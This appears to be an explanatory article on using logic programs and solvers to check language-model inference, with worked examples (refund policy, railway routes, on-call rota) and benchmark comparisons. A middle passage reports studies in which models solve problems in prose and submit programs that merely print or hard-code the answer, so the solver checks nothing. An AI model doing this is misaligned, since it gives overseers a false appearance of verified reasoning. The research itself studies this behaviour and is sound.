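# Logic Programming as a Check on AI Reasoning, and Its Limits for Higher-Order and Pragmatic Inference

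## What is checked when a logic program checks an AI's inference?

In logic programming, a person writes facts and if-then rules, and a general-purpose engine works out what follows from them. Alain Colmerauer's group in Marseille completed the first version of Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, in 1972. Colmerauer wanted a machine that could converse with people, and Prolog grew out of his experiments with French and with automatic theorem proving (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond*, 2022).

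Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, can now hold the conversation, and logic programs have found a different use in checking what those models infer. A language model can write out its reasoning step by step, but the steps are weak evidence that its inference is sound. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2025) cites findings that the written reasoning need not match how the model reached its answer. Nothing inside the model ensures that each step follows from the one before, either.

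In hybrid systems, therefore, the language model translates the problem into a formal language, a solver does the inference, and the language model reports the result in words. A solver is any program that derives conclusions from formal premises by fixed rules. In *PrologMCP*, Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) built a reusable server for this, through which a language model can load a Prolog program, run queries and read error reports. They tested it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They instruct the model to act as a "mechanical translator" and not to solve the problem itself. It must supply the program and one query, which should succeed exactly when the answer to the user's question is "true". If the program fails to load or run, the model receives the error message and can try again, up to five attempts in all. A program that runs but mistranslates the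 problem produces no error message.

### A refund policy as a logic program

Suppose a shop has this policy: "We refund any item that comes back on time, unless it is a final-sale item. An item is on time if it comes back within 30 days. Clearance items are final sale." The shop's records show that the kettle came back after 12 days and that the lamp is a clearance item. A customer asks whether she gets a refund for the kettle. A language model might translate the policy, the records and the question into a logic program as follows.

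```
refund(X)     :- on_time(X), \+ final_sale(X).
on_time(X)    :- days(X, D), D =< 30.
final_sale(X) :- clearance(X).

days(kettle, 12).
clearance(lamp).

?- refund(kettle).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", `\+` means "not", and capital letters are variables. Each rule is a general statement. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) explains Prolog rules in the notation of first-order logic. In that notation, the rule about clearance items is ∀x (clearance(x) → final_sale(x)), which means "for every x, if x is a clearance item, x is final sale". In first-order logic, "for all" and "there is" range over individuals such as kettles and lamps, not over properties or relations.

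A Horn clause is a rule with at most one conclusion and any number of conditions joined by "and". The rule about clearance items is a Horn clause, and so is each fact, since a fact is a rule without conditions. The refund rule is not a Horn clause, because one of its conditions is negated.

Prolog works backwards from the query to the facts. It takes the leftmost open goal, finds a rule whose conclusion matches it, replaces the goal with that rule's conditions, and repeats this until no goals remain. Robert Kowalski described this procedure, called SLD-resolution, in 1974, and according to *A Survey of the Proof-Theoretic Foundations of Logic Programming* (2021), Krzysztof Apt and Maarten van Emden named it in 1982. Prolog matches goals to conclusions by unification, which finds values for the variables that make two expressions identical while fixing as little as possible. In *The Logic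 Programming Paradigm and Prolog*, Apt gives the example of f(x, a) and f(b, y), which become identical when x is b and y is a. The full run for the kettle example follows.

| Goals still open | What happens |
|---|---|
| `refund(kettle)` | Unifies with the conclusion of the refund rule; X becomes kettle |
| `on_time(kettle), \+ final_sale(kettle)` | The on-time rule replaces the leftmost goal with its own conditions |
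| `days(kettle, D), D =< 30, \+ final_sale(kettle)` | Unifies with the recorded fact; D becomes 12 |
| `12 =< 30, \+ final_sale(kettle)` | The built-in arithmetic test succeeds |
| `\+ final_sale(kettle)` | A side search for `final_sale(kettle)` leads to `clearance(kettle)`, which matches no fact; the side search fails, so the negated goal succeeds |
| none | The answer is "true" |

The language model turns "true" into "Yes, you will get a refund for the kettle."

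The records contain no statement that the kettle is *not* a clearance item, so Prolog derived the row about final sale using negation as failure, which treats "not P" as established when the attempt to prove P fails. This relies on the closed-world assumption, the rule that whatever cannot be derived from the program counts as false. According to Körner and colleagues, Prolog already had negation as failure in 1973. In 1978, Keith Clark showed how a program must be read for negation as failure to be correct, and Raymond Reiter formalized the closed-world assumption. Reiter justified the assumption by arguing that in some domains every true statement of the relevant kind is known, so absence from the records is good evidence of falsehood. This is the case in a stockroom where staff log every clearance item. But if the kettle is a clearance item that somebody forgot to log, the customer gets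 money she was not owed, even though every row of the table still passes the check.

### What the solver guarantees

Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are true. A proof method is sound if it derives only what the premises entail, and complete if it can derive everything they entail. Van Emden and Kowalski (1976) connected these notions to computation in *The Semantics of Predicate Logic as a Programming Language*. They treated running a logic program as a kind of proof, and defined what the program computes in terms of the situations that make its sentences true.

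Does the refund program entail that the kettle qualifies? Read as ordinary logic, with `\+` as plain "not", it does not. There are situations in which all three rules and both facts hold and the kettle happens to be a clearance item as well. Clark's answer was to read the program as stronger than it looks, by turning each "if" into "if and only if". An item is then final sale if and only if it is a clearance item, and something is a clearance item if and only if it is the lamp:

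final_sale(x) ↔ clearance(x)  and  clearance(x) ↔ x = lamp.

With the added premise that the kettle is not the lamp, it follows that the kettle is not final sale. The solver's answer therefore follows from the policy together with the claim that the policy and the records are complete. That claim came from the choice of programming language, not from the shop or from anything anyone typed in.

For pure Horn clauses, SLD-resolution is sound and, with one proviso, complete. *Checking the Quality of Clinical Guidelines using Automated Reasoning Tools* (2008), which applies the method to medical protocols, gives the proviso: the search has to go breadth-first, advancing all lines of attack together. Prolog goes depth-first, trying rules from top to bottom and following each as far as it leads, because this is cheap and predictable. Suppose the shop adds the rule that if the lamp belongs to the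 same order as the kettle, then the kettle belongs to the same order as the lamp, and writes it in general form above the facts:

```
same_order(X, Y) :- same_order(Y, X).
same_order(kettle, lamp).
```

When asked whether the kettle and the lamp belong together, Prolog keeps swapping the two names and never reaches the fact on the next line of the program.

Negation can produce wrong answers as well as missing ones. Apt points out that negation as failure agrees with ordinary "not" only if the search for the negated goal always ends and the goal contains no variables without values. If the refund rule's two conditions are reversed, the query `refund(X)`, which asks which items qualify, makes Prolog evaluate `\+ final_sale(X)` before X has a value. Prolog searches for any final-sale item and finds the lamp, so the negation fails and Prolog reports that no item qualifies. The customer loses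 her refund because of the order of the conditions, even though "A and B" means the same as "B and A" in logic. In the 1970s, Verónica Dahl found a remedy, which is to postpone a negated goal until all its variables have values.

A rarer error in unification arises because most Prolog systems, by default, do not test whether a variable occurs inside the expression about to become its value. Apt notes that skipping the test saves time and is occasionally unsound. From `younger(X, mother(X))`, which states that everybody is younger than their mother, a system without the test will derive `younger(Y, Y)`, that somebody is younger than themselves, by making Y equal to `mother(Y)`.

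Solvers fail in only a few ways, which logicians have described precisely and engineers can guard against, so they are not unreliable in the way language models are. For example, the server that Mensfelt and colleagues built stops a search that runs too deep and reports the cutoff, so that an unfinished search isn't mistaken for a "no".

### Finding a proof and checking one

The table for the kettle is a proof, and a reader can verify it row by row without being good at logic. Finding a proof is harder because a solver has to try rules that lead nowhere. For first-order logic in general, a systematic search will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows, but it may go on forever if the conclusion doesn't follow. A proof checker is a small program that verifies a finished proof step by step. A person who doubts the result has to trust only the checker, not the program that found the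 proof.

The "not" row takes the most work to check. To confirm that `on_time(kettle)` holds, a checker needs one rule and one fact. To confirm that `final_sale(kettle)` has no proof, it must go through every rule and fact that could have supplied one, which is trivial for a five-line program but not for a tax code.

Prolog can produce the material for such a check. The PrologMCP server includes a tool that returns the proof as a tree, with each goal above the subgoals that established it. Mensfelt and colleagues had little chance to test it, since every program in their experiments loaded and ran at the first attempt and the inspection tools went unused. In *LogicGraph* (2026), a language model instead looks for the proof in ordinary prose, and a further prompt is used to rewrite each step in the input format of Prover9, an automatic theorem prover, for verification. The prover then has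 to prove only one step at a time. However, each step needs its own translation, and a mistranslated step can pass or fail because of the translation rather than the reasoning in the prose.

### Three links, one of them secured

An answer from a hybrid system depends on three steps: translating the text into a formula, deriving a conclusion from the formula, and translating the conclusion back into words. Under the conditions above, the solver guarantees that the second step is correct, but it cannot check the other two.

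The solver treats `final_sale` as an arbitrary label, so renaming it `p1` throughout would not affect whether the derivation succeeds. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automatically translating natural language into a formal language, concludes that a formula can be called faithful to a text only once the meanings of its symbols and the relevant background knowledge are fixed. The formula is then faithful if it holds exactly when the text is true. The refund program leaves much of this unspecified. For example, `days(kettle, 12)` might count from purchase or from delivery, and the policy's "within 30 days" does not settle which.

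Even "unless" has more than one translation. The puzzles that Mensfelt and colleagues used follow an unusual convention in which a "not" inside a rule is checked only against the facts stated at the outset, not against anything the rules derive. Under that convention the lamp, if it too came back on time, would earn a refund, because the records list it as a clearance item and only a rule makes it final sale. The same English words therefore give two programs with opposite answers, and Prolog would derive either answer correctly.

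A language model can also break this link by solving the problem itself. It can read the policy, decide that the kettle qualifies, and submit `refund(kettle).` as the entire program. The solver would then confirm the query in one step without checking anything about the policy.

Mellgren and colleagues saw something similar happen during training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to solve school arithmetic problems using Prolog, rewarding it for right answers, Prolog syntax and tidy formatting. Their most accurate version got about 90% of 375 validation problems right, but fewer than 2% of its programs passed a modest structural test, which required at least one predicate defined by the program and at least one arithmetic constraint. The model reasoned in prose and used Prolog only for the last calculation. The paper describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and auditability.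 The trade-off was large with some prompts, but the results are better than that description suggests. A version with an extra reward for program structure and a prompt to review its own work reached 88% accuracy, and 91% of its programs passed the test. Both versions could generate up to twenty programs per problem. When each was limited to one, the accuracy gap widened to 85% against 72%.

In larger models that nobody had trained in this way, the habit is common but usually harmless. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B to formalize scheduling, planning and logic-grid problems. In 85% of the attempts, the model began solving the problem in prose before it wrote the program. Most programs still computed the answer themselves. Of the 1,791 that ran,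 163 copied at least part of the answer from the prose, and 47 only printed it. Forty of those 47 came from one model on one set of problems in Python, an ordinary programming language with no solver behind it, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a logic program would print an answer without computing it.

When the answer in the prose was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong too, whereas about a third of the 84 that computed the answer independently got it right. When the prose was right, all the printing programs passed, so a test that looks only at outputs could not have distinguished them from programs that computed the answer. Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced solving in prose by about a quarter. Hiding the problem's values until the program ran reduced it by 97%, with no loss of accuracy. In the refund case, hiding the values would mean that the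 language model sees the policy but not the number of days.

The step from the formal conclusion to its wording gets less attention. Prolog's output for the kettle was "true". A language model might report, "The kettle is not a clearance item, so you get a refund", which presents a missing record as an established fact. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a system for exploring arguments about a case, has a language model explain the formal outcome in prose. Before the user sees a draft, the server checks that every citation exists in the document collection and every quotation matches its source passage. A failed draft goes back once for correction, and if it fails again, the user sees a short notice instead. Such checks catch invented quotations, but they would miss the error in the kettle sentence because it quotes nothing.

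Even a careful translator would face two difficulties. The first is that the formal language may be unable to express the statement. Suppose the shop promises that a replacement item keeps every entitlement the original had. The natural formula is ∀P (P(original) → P(replacement)), where P stands for any entitlement. This formula belongs to higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties, relations and functions. A first-order program can have one rule for refunds and another for the warranty, but the promise also covers entitlements that nobody has listed.

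The other difficulty is meaning that the text never states. Under the policy, an item is on time *if* it comes back within 30 days. The policy has no "only if", so strictly it leaves open whether an item returned on day 31 is on time. Customers conclude that it isn't, because they assume a shop with a more generous rule would have mentioned it. Prolog also answers no, but it agrees with them only by luck, because it treats anything it can't derive as false. If the shop writes that some clearance items qualify for store credit, customers will infer that not all of them do, although the sentence would still be true if they all did. Linguists call this an implicature, something a speaker conveys that the sentence doesn't entail. A translator who writes down only what the sentence entails will leave out the implicature, and one who adds it makes a judgement about the shop's intentions that no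 solver can check.

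## What can first-order logic programs express, and what can they not?

*Horn Clause Queries and Generalizations* (Chandra and Harel, 1985) shows that Horn programs can express some questions about a database that no first-order formula can, even though every Horn clause is itself a first-order formula. It also shows that some questions expressible in first-order logic are beyond Horn programs. Someone translating a text for a solver therefore has to choose a language before choosing a formula, and the language that suits one sentence may not suit the next.

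### Following links any number of times

A railway company records which stations have a direct link, and a traveller wants to know whether she can get from Ash to Cedar with any number of changes. Datalog is logic programming without function symbols, which are symbols such as `mother` in `mother(X)` that build new names out of old ones. Without them, a program over a finite database has only finitely many possible conclusions, so every query terminates. Two Datalog rules define the routes:

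```
route(X, Y) :- link(X, Y).
route(X, Y) :- link(X, Z), route(Z, Y).

link(ash, birch).    link(birch, cedar).
link(dale, elm).     link(elm, dale).
```

A Datalog engine can work forwards from the facts. In the first pass, the upper rule adds a route for each of the four links. In the second, the lower rule adds a route from Ash to Cedar and round trips from Dale to Dale and from Elm to Elm. A third pass adds nothing, so the engine stops with seven routes. These routes and the recorded links make up the program's least model, the smallest set of facts that makes every rule true. Everything outside it counts as false, so the traveller also learns that no route leads from Ash to Dale.

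The same two rules are weaker when read as ordinary first-order formulas. They would also be true if every station had a route to every other, because neither rule excludes any route. The formulas therefore entail that there is a route from Ash to Cedar, but not that there is none from Ash to Dale. A first-order prover with these premises could confirm every route that exists but could never confirm that one is missing.

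Clark's "if and only if" reading, which fixed the refund policy, does not fix this program. Dale's only link goes to Elm, and Elm's only link goes back to Dale, so under that reading Dale has a route to Ash if and only if Elm does. This condition holds if neither has a route, but also if both do, with each route justifying the other. The least model excludes both routes because each could be derived only after the other.

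No first-order formula can define `route` exactly. Keller (2004), in *Some Remarks on the Definability of Transitive Closure*, argues this from compactness, a property of first-order logic. If every finite selection from a set of first-order sentences can be true together, then the whole set can. Suppose some formula did define `route`. For two stations, c and d, we can add the sentences "there is a route from c to d", "no single link leads from c to d", "no chain of two links leads from c to d", and so on for every length. Any finite selection of these can be true together, since the shortest chain from c to d may be longer than any the selection rules out. By compactness, they can then all be true together. But that would give c a route to d with no chain of links between them, which contradicts the definition of `route`.

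Keller's own version of the proof has a gap, because each of its sentences may concern a different pair of stations and an infinitely long railway line satisfies them all. Using the same pair in every sentence, as above, repairs the proof. The argument also relies on infinite networks, but Chandra and Harel cite an earlier result that reachability is not a first-order query on finite databases either.

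Horn programs have a different limit, because adding facts to the database can never remove an answer. For example, a new link may create routes but never removes one. But a new link can change the answer to "Is there a station with no outgoing link?" from yes to no, so no Horn program expresses this question, although a short first-order formula does. Allowing negation in the conditions of rules removes this limit. According to Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, in *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming* (2001), Datalog with negation but without recursion, meaning that no predicate depends on itself, expresses exactly the first-order queries. Adding recursion allows it to express reachability as well.

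When a database lists every fact, Datalog with negation can express everything that first-order logic can, but it cannot when the premises leave open which facts hold.

### The key in the desk or the safe

A key is in the desk or in the safe. Ann can open both, so she can get at anything in either place. In first-order logic, the premises are:

- in(key, desk) ∨ in(key, safe)
- ∀x (in(x, desk) → can_get(ann, x))
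- ∀x (in(x, safe) → can_get(ann, x))

It follows that Ann can get the key. The statements about the desk and the safe are Horn clauses, but the "or" statement is not, because its conclusion has two alternatives and a Horn clause allows only one.

Rewording the "or" statement would not help, because if two situations both satisfy a set of Horn clauses, so does the situation that contains only the facts they share. Suppose the key is only in the desk in one situation and only in the safe in another. Both situations satisfy the "or" statement, but they have no location in common. Any Horn clauses that permit both must therefore also permit a situation in which the key is in neither place and the statement is false.

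A first-order prover has no such difficulty. Provers commonly assume that the conclusion is false and look for a contradiction:

| Step | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬can_get(ann, key) | Assumption, for contradiction |
| 2 | ¬in(key, desk) | Step 1 and the premise about the desk |
| 3 | in(key, safe) | Step 2 and "desk or safe" |
| 4 | can_get(ann, key) | Step 3 and the premise about the safe |
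| 5 | Contradiction | Steps 1 and 4 |

Step 3 holds only under the assumption, so the proof never settles where the key actually is.

Answer set programming reaches the conclusion by another path. In this kind of logic programming, a program may have several acceptable models, called stable models, and the solver searches for them. It also allows "or" in the conclusion of a rule, written here as a vertical bar:

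```
in(key, desk) | in(key, safe).
can_get(ann, X) :- in(X, desk).
can_get(ann, X) :- in(X, safe).
```

This program has two stable models, one with the key in the desk and one with it in the safe, and `can_get(ann, key)` is true in both. *The Power of Negation in Higher-Order Datalog* (Charalambidis, Kostopoulos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes cautious reasoning, where an answer must be true in every stable model, from brave reasoning, where it must be true in at least one. Cautious reasoning correctly concludes that Ann can get the key. Brave reasoning would also conclude that the key is in the desk and that it is in the safe, which is useful for listing possibilities but wrong as a report of what follows from the program.

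Dantsin and colleagues note that for a program without negation, like this one, a plain fact is true in every minimal model exactly when the premises entail it. A model is minimal if no model contains only some of its facts, and the stable models of such a program are its minimal ones. A negative statement, however, can be true in every minimal model without being entailed. No stable model puts the key in both places, which is correct because a key can't be in two places at once. But suppose the text is "Ben speaks French or German" and the translator adds the fact that Ben speaks English and a rule that anyone who also speaks both French and German is trilingual. The solver will then report that Ben is not trilingual, although the text allows that he speaks both.

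The simple closed-world assumption would do worse. Neither location can be derived from the "or" statement, so both would count as false, which contradicts the statement. Dantsin and colleagues describe Jack Minker's 1982 fix, which counts a fact as false only if it is absent from every minimal model.

### Silent records and people without names

A diner with a nut allergy asks whether the soup is safe. The kitchen has recorded nothing about nuts in the soup. Here are two rules that a translator might write for "A dish is safe if it does not contain nuts":

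```
safe(D) :- dish(D), not nuts(D).
safe(D) :- dish(D), -nuts(D).
```

With the upper rule, the soup is safe because the solver cannot derive that it contains nuts, whereas the lower rule requires the solver to derive that it does *not* contain nuts, so a missing entry is no longer enough. The minus sign is strong negation, which Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) added to logic programs under stable models in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*. They also showed that a simple preprocessor can remove it, in effect by replacing `-nuts` with a new predicate such as `nut_free`. A Prolog programmer can do the same by hand.

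With strong negation, a fact can have three statuses in a stable model: true if the model contains it, false if the model contains its strong negation, and unknown if the model contains neither. Plain Horn rules never yield a negative conclusion at all, and the closed-world assumption yields one for everything they leave out. Strong negation lets the translator decide this predicate by predicate. If the kitchen really does log every dish with nuts, one more rule restores the closed world for nuts alone:

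```
-nuts(D) :- dish(D), not nuts(D).
```

The claim that the records are complete is now an explicit line in the program, where a reader can object to it. In the refund program, the claim was implicit in the use of Prolog.

A first-order prover makes no closed-world assumption. It can try to prove that the soup contains nuts and, separately, that it doesn't. If both searches finish without a proof, the answer is "unknown". But if a search runs out of time, the premises may not settle the question, or the proof may just be long.

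Individuals without names cause a different problem. "Every employee has a manager" becomes ∀x (employee(x) → ∃y manages(y, x)), where ∃y means "there is a y". A logic programming rule has no place for "there is" in its conclusion. The rule `manages(Y, X) :- employee(X)` would mean that everybody manages every employee. The usual remedy is to invent a name for the missing person:

```
manages(boss(X), X) :- employee(X).
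```

Now `boss(ann)` stands for whoever manages Ann, and the query about whether Ann has a manager correctly succeeds. But `boss` is a function symbol, so the program is no longer Datalog. If every manager is also an employee, the program generates `boss(ann)`, `boss(boss(ann))` and so on without end.

The invented names also produce false conclusions, because the least-model reading treats differently written names as different individuals. If Bruno manages both Ann and Carl, the original sentence is true, yet Prolog will answer that Bruno does not manage Ann and that Ann and Carl have different managers. Database researchers call such placeholders for unidentified individuals null values. *Relational Theories* proposes a translation of databases with null values into logic programs that run on answer set solvers. This translation stays closer to the databases' first-order meaning than an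 earlier one by Bonnie Traylor and Michael Gelfond. The difficulty is therefore manageable, but only if the translator notices that the text mentions someone it does not identify.

### Three readings of "not"

Negation as failure is easy to interpret when no predicate depends, directly or indirectly, on its own negation. In the refund program, whether an item is final sale does not depend on refunds, so an engine can work out which items are final sale before it applies "not". Logicians call such a program stratified because its predicates can be placed on numbered levels, with each rule's negated conditions on a lower level than its conclusion and its other conditions on the same level or lower. The engine computes a least model level by level. The result is the same for every valid numbering, and Dantsin and colleagues report a general consensus that this model gives the right meaning for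 stratified programs.

Suppose a hospital has this rota: "Ann is on call unless Ben is. Ben is on call unless Ann is. The ward has cover if either is on call."

```
on_call(ann) :- not on_call(ben).
on_call(ben) :- not on_call(ann).
covered :- on_call(ann).
covered :- on_call(ben).
```

No numbering works here, because each doctor would have to be settled before the other. If `not` were written as `\+`, Prolog would switch between the two rules until it ran out of memory.

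Stable-model semantics, which Gelfond and Lifschitz introduced in 1988, handles the circle by guessing a set of facts and testing it. One guess is that Ann is on call, Ben is not, and the ward has cover. The test first deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the guess contradicts, which removes Ben's rule. It then drops the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, since the guess satisfies them, and this leaves `on_call(ann)` as a plain fact. In the least model of the reduced program, Ann is on call and the ward has cover. This matches the guess, so the guess is a stable model. By symmetry, so is the one with Ben on call. The guess that both are on call fails because it deletes both rules, leaving nothing to put either of them on call. The guess that neither is on call fails too, because both rules then become facts that put both on call.

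Well-founded semantics gives every program exactly one model, in which each fact is true, false or unknown. The engine first lets every "not" condition succeed, which gives the most that could be true. For the rota, this means that both doctors are on call and the ward has cover. The engine then evaluates "not" against that result, so both "not" conditions fail and nothing can be derived. Further rounds alternate between these two results. Facts in both results are true, facts in neither are false, and the rest are unknown. Everything in the rota is therefore unknown, including whether the ward has cover. Well-founded semantics can't conclude that it does, because that requires reasoning by cases, as the key example did. "Unknown" also has a different meaning here than in the soup example, where the kitchen's records lacked the information. Here, it results from rules that refer to each other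 in a circle.

Some programs have no stable model. If Ann's rule were "Ann is on call unless Ann is on call", no guess would pass the test. Every statement would then be true in every stable model, because there are none, so a hybrid system that uses cautious reasoning must check that at least one stable model exists before it reports an answer. Well-founded semantics would mark Ann's status, and whatever depends on it, as unknown without affecting the rest of the program. For stratified programs the choice doesn't matter, since all three readings give the same single model.

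Language models find this kind of search hard to do on their own. In *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?*, Ren, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, including DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode, on three tasks involving answer set programs. The models did relatively well at classifying a fact as true, false or unknown and at checking a proposed stable model, but they struggled to compute one. Scores on all three tasks dropped significantly for programs collected from public sources. The scores are dated because stronger models have appeared since, but the pattern favors leaving the search to a solver.

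### How much each language can compute

Complexity theory gives a more general measure of these languages. A language *captures* a class of problems if it expresses every query in the class and no others. *The Expressive Power of Higher-Order Datalog* (Charalambidis, Nomikos and Rondogiannis, 2019) starts from the classical result that Datalog captures polynomial time on ordered databases. Polynomial time covers the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Dantsin and colleagues add the condition that rules must be allowed to negate the relations stored in the database, since plain Datalog cannot detect that a fact is missing.

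A database is ordered if it records a first element, a last element and the successor of each element in between. Without an order, not even Datalog with this limited negation can determine whether a company has an even number of employees. With one, it can go down the list and alternate:

```
odd(X)  :- first(X).
even(Y) :- odd(X), next(X, Y).
odd(Y)  :- even(X), next(X, Y).
even_total :- last(X), even(X).
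```

The order is needed because a computer reads its input in some sequence, whereas a relation is an unordered set. In their 2025 paper, Charalambidis and colleagues call the ordering assumption "rather strong". That is true in theory, but in practice a translator can easily meet it by sorting the employees by name and adding the order as facts. Counting in general, which "most" requires, needs more machinery than this. Immerman, in *Languages That Capture Complexity Classes*, starts instead from first-order logic and reaches polynomial time by adding a least-fixed-point operator, which supplies the repeated passes that made the railway example work.

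Answer set programs can express more. Charalambidis and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that Datalog with negation under stable models captures NP under brave reasoning. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a school can draw up a timetable without clashes, where the timetable is the certificate. Under cautious reasoning, the same language captures co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have such certificates. Neither result needs an ordered database, because a stable model can include a guessed order. Allowing "or" in conclusions generally increases expressive power further, but not for programs like the one about the key, where a pair of "unless" rules like the rota's could replace the "or". Letting variables range over relations increases it again.

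All these results assume that the rules are fixed and only the data grows. If the rules grow too, answering a Datalog query can take exponential time. This higher bound applies when a language model writes a new program for each question, although the worst case matters little for a program of five rules.

Function symbols remove the ceiling. With 0 for zero and s(X) for the number after X, a few Horn clauses define addition:

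```
plus(X, 0, X).
plus(X, s(Y), s(Z)) :- plus(X, Y, Z).
```

Multiplication takes two more clauses. A user can then query whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, but Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every equation. Horn clauses with function symbols are Turing-complete, meaning they can express any computation a computer can carry out.

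This also limits first-order provers. Deciding whether a Horn program entails a fact is a special case of deciding first-order entailment, so no algorithm can do the latter in general either. First-order validity, or truth in every situation, is therefore only semi-decidable, meaning that a search can confirm every valid formula but cannot reject every invalid one. Dantsin and colleagues report that when programs allow both function symbols and unrestricted negation, their consequences under well-founded or stable-model semantics are far beyond what any search could enumerate, so a search cannot even confirm all of them. A practical solver has to restrict the programs it accepts or give up completeness.

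### Computing an answer without expressing the premise

Since Prolog is Turing-complete, it can also solve the problem of the key, with a program such as this one:

```
possible(key, desk).   opens(ann, desk).
possible(key, safe).   opens(ann, safe).

can_get(P, X) :- \+ (possible(X, L), \+ opens(P, L)).
```

The rule means that a person can get an object if it has no possible location that the person cannot open. The query `can_get(ann, key)` correctly succeeds. But in place of the premise "The key is in the desk or in the safe", the program contains two facts joined by "and". These facts express the premise only if `possible` lists every place where the key might be, and nothing in the program's logical reading connects `possible` to where the key is.

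The difference shows when somebody changes the program. If somebody asks whether Ann can get an umbrella that nobody has recorded, Prolog answers yes, because the umbrella has no possible locations and therefore none that Ann cannot open. If a colleague reports that the key is not in the desk, a first-order prover can take the report as another premise and conclude that the key is in the safe, whereas in the Prolog program somebody has to find and delete a fact.

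A programmer could go further and write a first-order prover in Prolog. The premises would then be data for that prover, and a successful Prolog run would show only that the prover had returned "yes", so anyone checking the answer would also have to check the prover. Turing-completeness therefore tells us only whether a program can compute the answer. To compare a program with its source, a reader also needs the program's logical reading to match what the text means. The table applies that stricter standard.

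| Task | Prolog | Datalog | Answer set programming | First-order prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following links any number of times | Yes, but a loop in the network can trap the search | Yes, and the search always ends | Yes | Confirms routes that exist, but never that one is missing |
| Reasoning by cases from "or" | No; needs the options listed as data | No; needs the options listed as data | Yes, as truth in every stable model | Yes |
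| Negative conclusions from complete records | Yes, by negation as failure | Yes, with stratified negation | Yes, with `not` | Only if further premises express the completeness |
| Telling "false" from "unknown" | Only with a separate predicate for the negative | Only with a separate predicate for the negative | Yes, with strong negation | Yes, by attempting both proofs, but either search may run forever |
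| Individuals without names | Only through invented names, which count as new individuals | No | Only through invented names, which may multiply without end | Yes |
| Finding a combination that meets constraints, such as a timetable | Yes, by programmed search | Not for the hardest problems in NP, unless these have polynomial-time algorithms after all | Yes, with one stable model per solution | Poor fit: the task calls for a model, not a proof |
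| Numbers of any size | Yes, but the search may not end | No | Usually only up to a fixed bound | In part: no first-order axioms describe the natural numbers exactly |

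## How much does a solver help on problems that fit its language?

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for using a solver to carry out a language model's inference. Logic-LM, by Pan and colleagues, had a model translate each problem into a suitable formal language, such as rules for deduction or constraints for ordering puzzles. If the solver reported an error, the model could correct its translation. LINC, by Olausson and colleagues, always translated into first-order logic. It asked the model for several translations of each problem, ran each through the theorem prover Prover9, and took a majority vote of the results.

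Both groups compared their system with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning in prose before it answers. One test was ProofWriter, a collection of short texts that give facts and rules about invented people, each followed by a statement to classify as true, false or unknown. With GPT-4 as the translator, LINC beat chain-of-thought by 26 percentage points on this test, and Logic-LM beat it by about 12.

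Those figures come from *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026), which repeated the comparison with newer models. It used 600 ProofWriter problems of up to five steps, 500 PrOntoQA problems, whose rules describe made-up creatures ("every jompus is a wumpus"), and 300 LogicalDeduction problems, which ask for the order of a few objects. The model that translated the problems into formulas got one attempt at each, with no error messages or voting. If its formulas were malformed, the system picked an answer at random. Each cell gives the accuracy of prose reasoning, then of the solver.

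| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% / 98.7% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% / 98.7% | 100% / 100% | 99.7% / 98.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96.9% / 98.6% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% / 98.7% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.6% |

Averaged over the three tests, the solver changed accuracy by between −0.25 and +0.63 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this small effect to newer models' training in step-by-step reasoning. Their comparison is also stricter than those from 2023, in which Logic-LM allowed retries and LINC used voting. But that can explain little of the change since 2023, because when a model already scores 96% reasoning in prose, even a perfect solver pipeline can add less than four points.

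All four models have nearly identical solver scores on ProofWriter, so the remaining errors probably have a shared cause, such as the software that rewrites every model's formulas for the solver, or a few wrong labels.

Smaller models gave mixed results. Qwen3-32B gained between 2 and 10 points from the solver. Gemma3-27B gained 8 points on ProofWriter but lost 8 or 9 on each of the other tests. GPT-5-nano lost between 24 and 54 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that mid-sized open models can translate almost as well as GPT-5. This holds for Qwen3-32B, but it holds for Gemma3-27B only if translations that failed to run are excluded. The smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1 failed almost completely because they kept solving the problems in prose when the prompt asked for formulas.

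### When "not" has an unusual meaning

Mensfelt and colleagues built PrologMCP, a server named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. The server keeps each program loaded in a separate session, so the model can look up a rule or replace a faulty one without resending the whole program.

Mensfelt and colleagues tested this on PARARULE-Plus, a large computer-generated dataset of short texts about people and animals. A typical text lists facts such as "Harry is bad" and rules such as "If someone is not sad then they are nice", and ends with a statement to judge true or false. They used 400 problems that take two to five reasoning steps, balanced by number of steps and type of rule.

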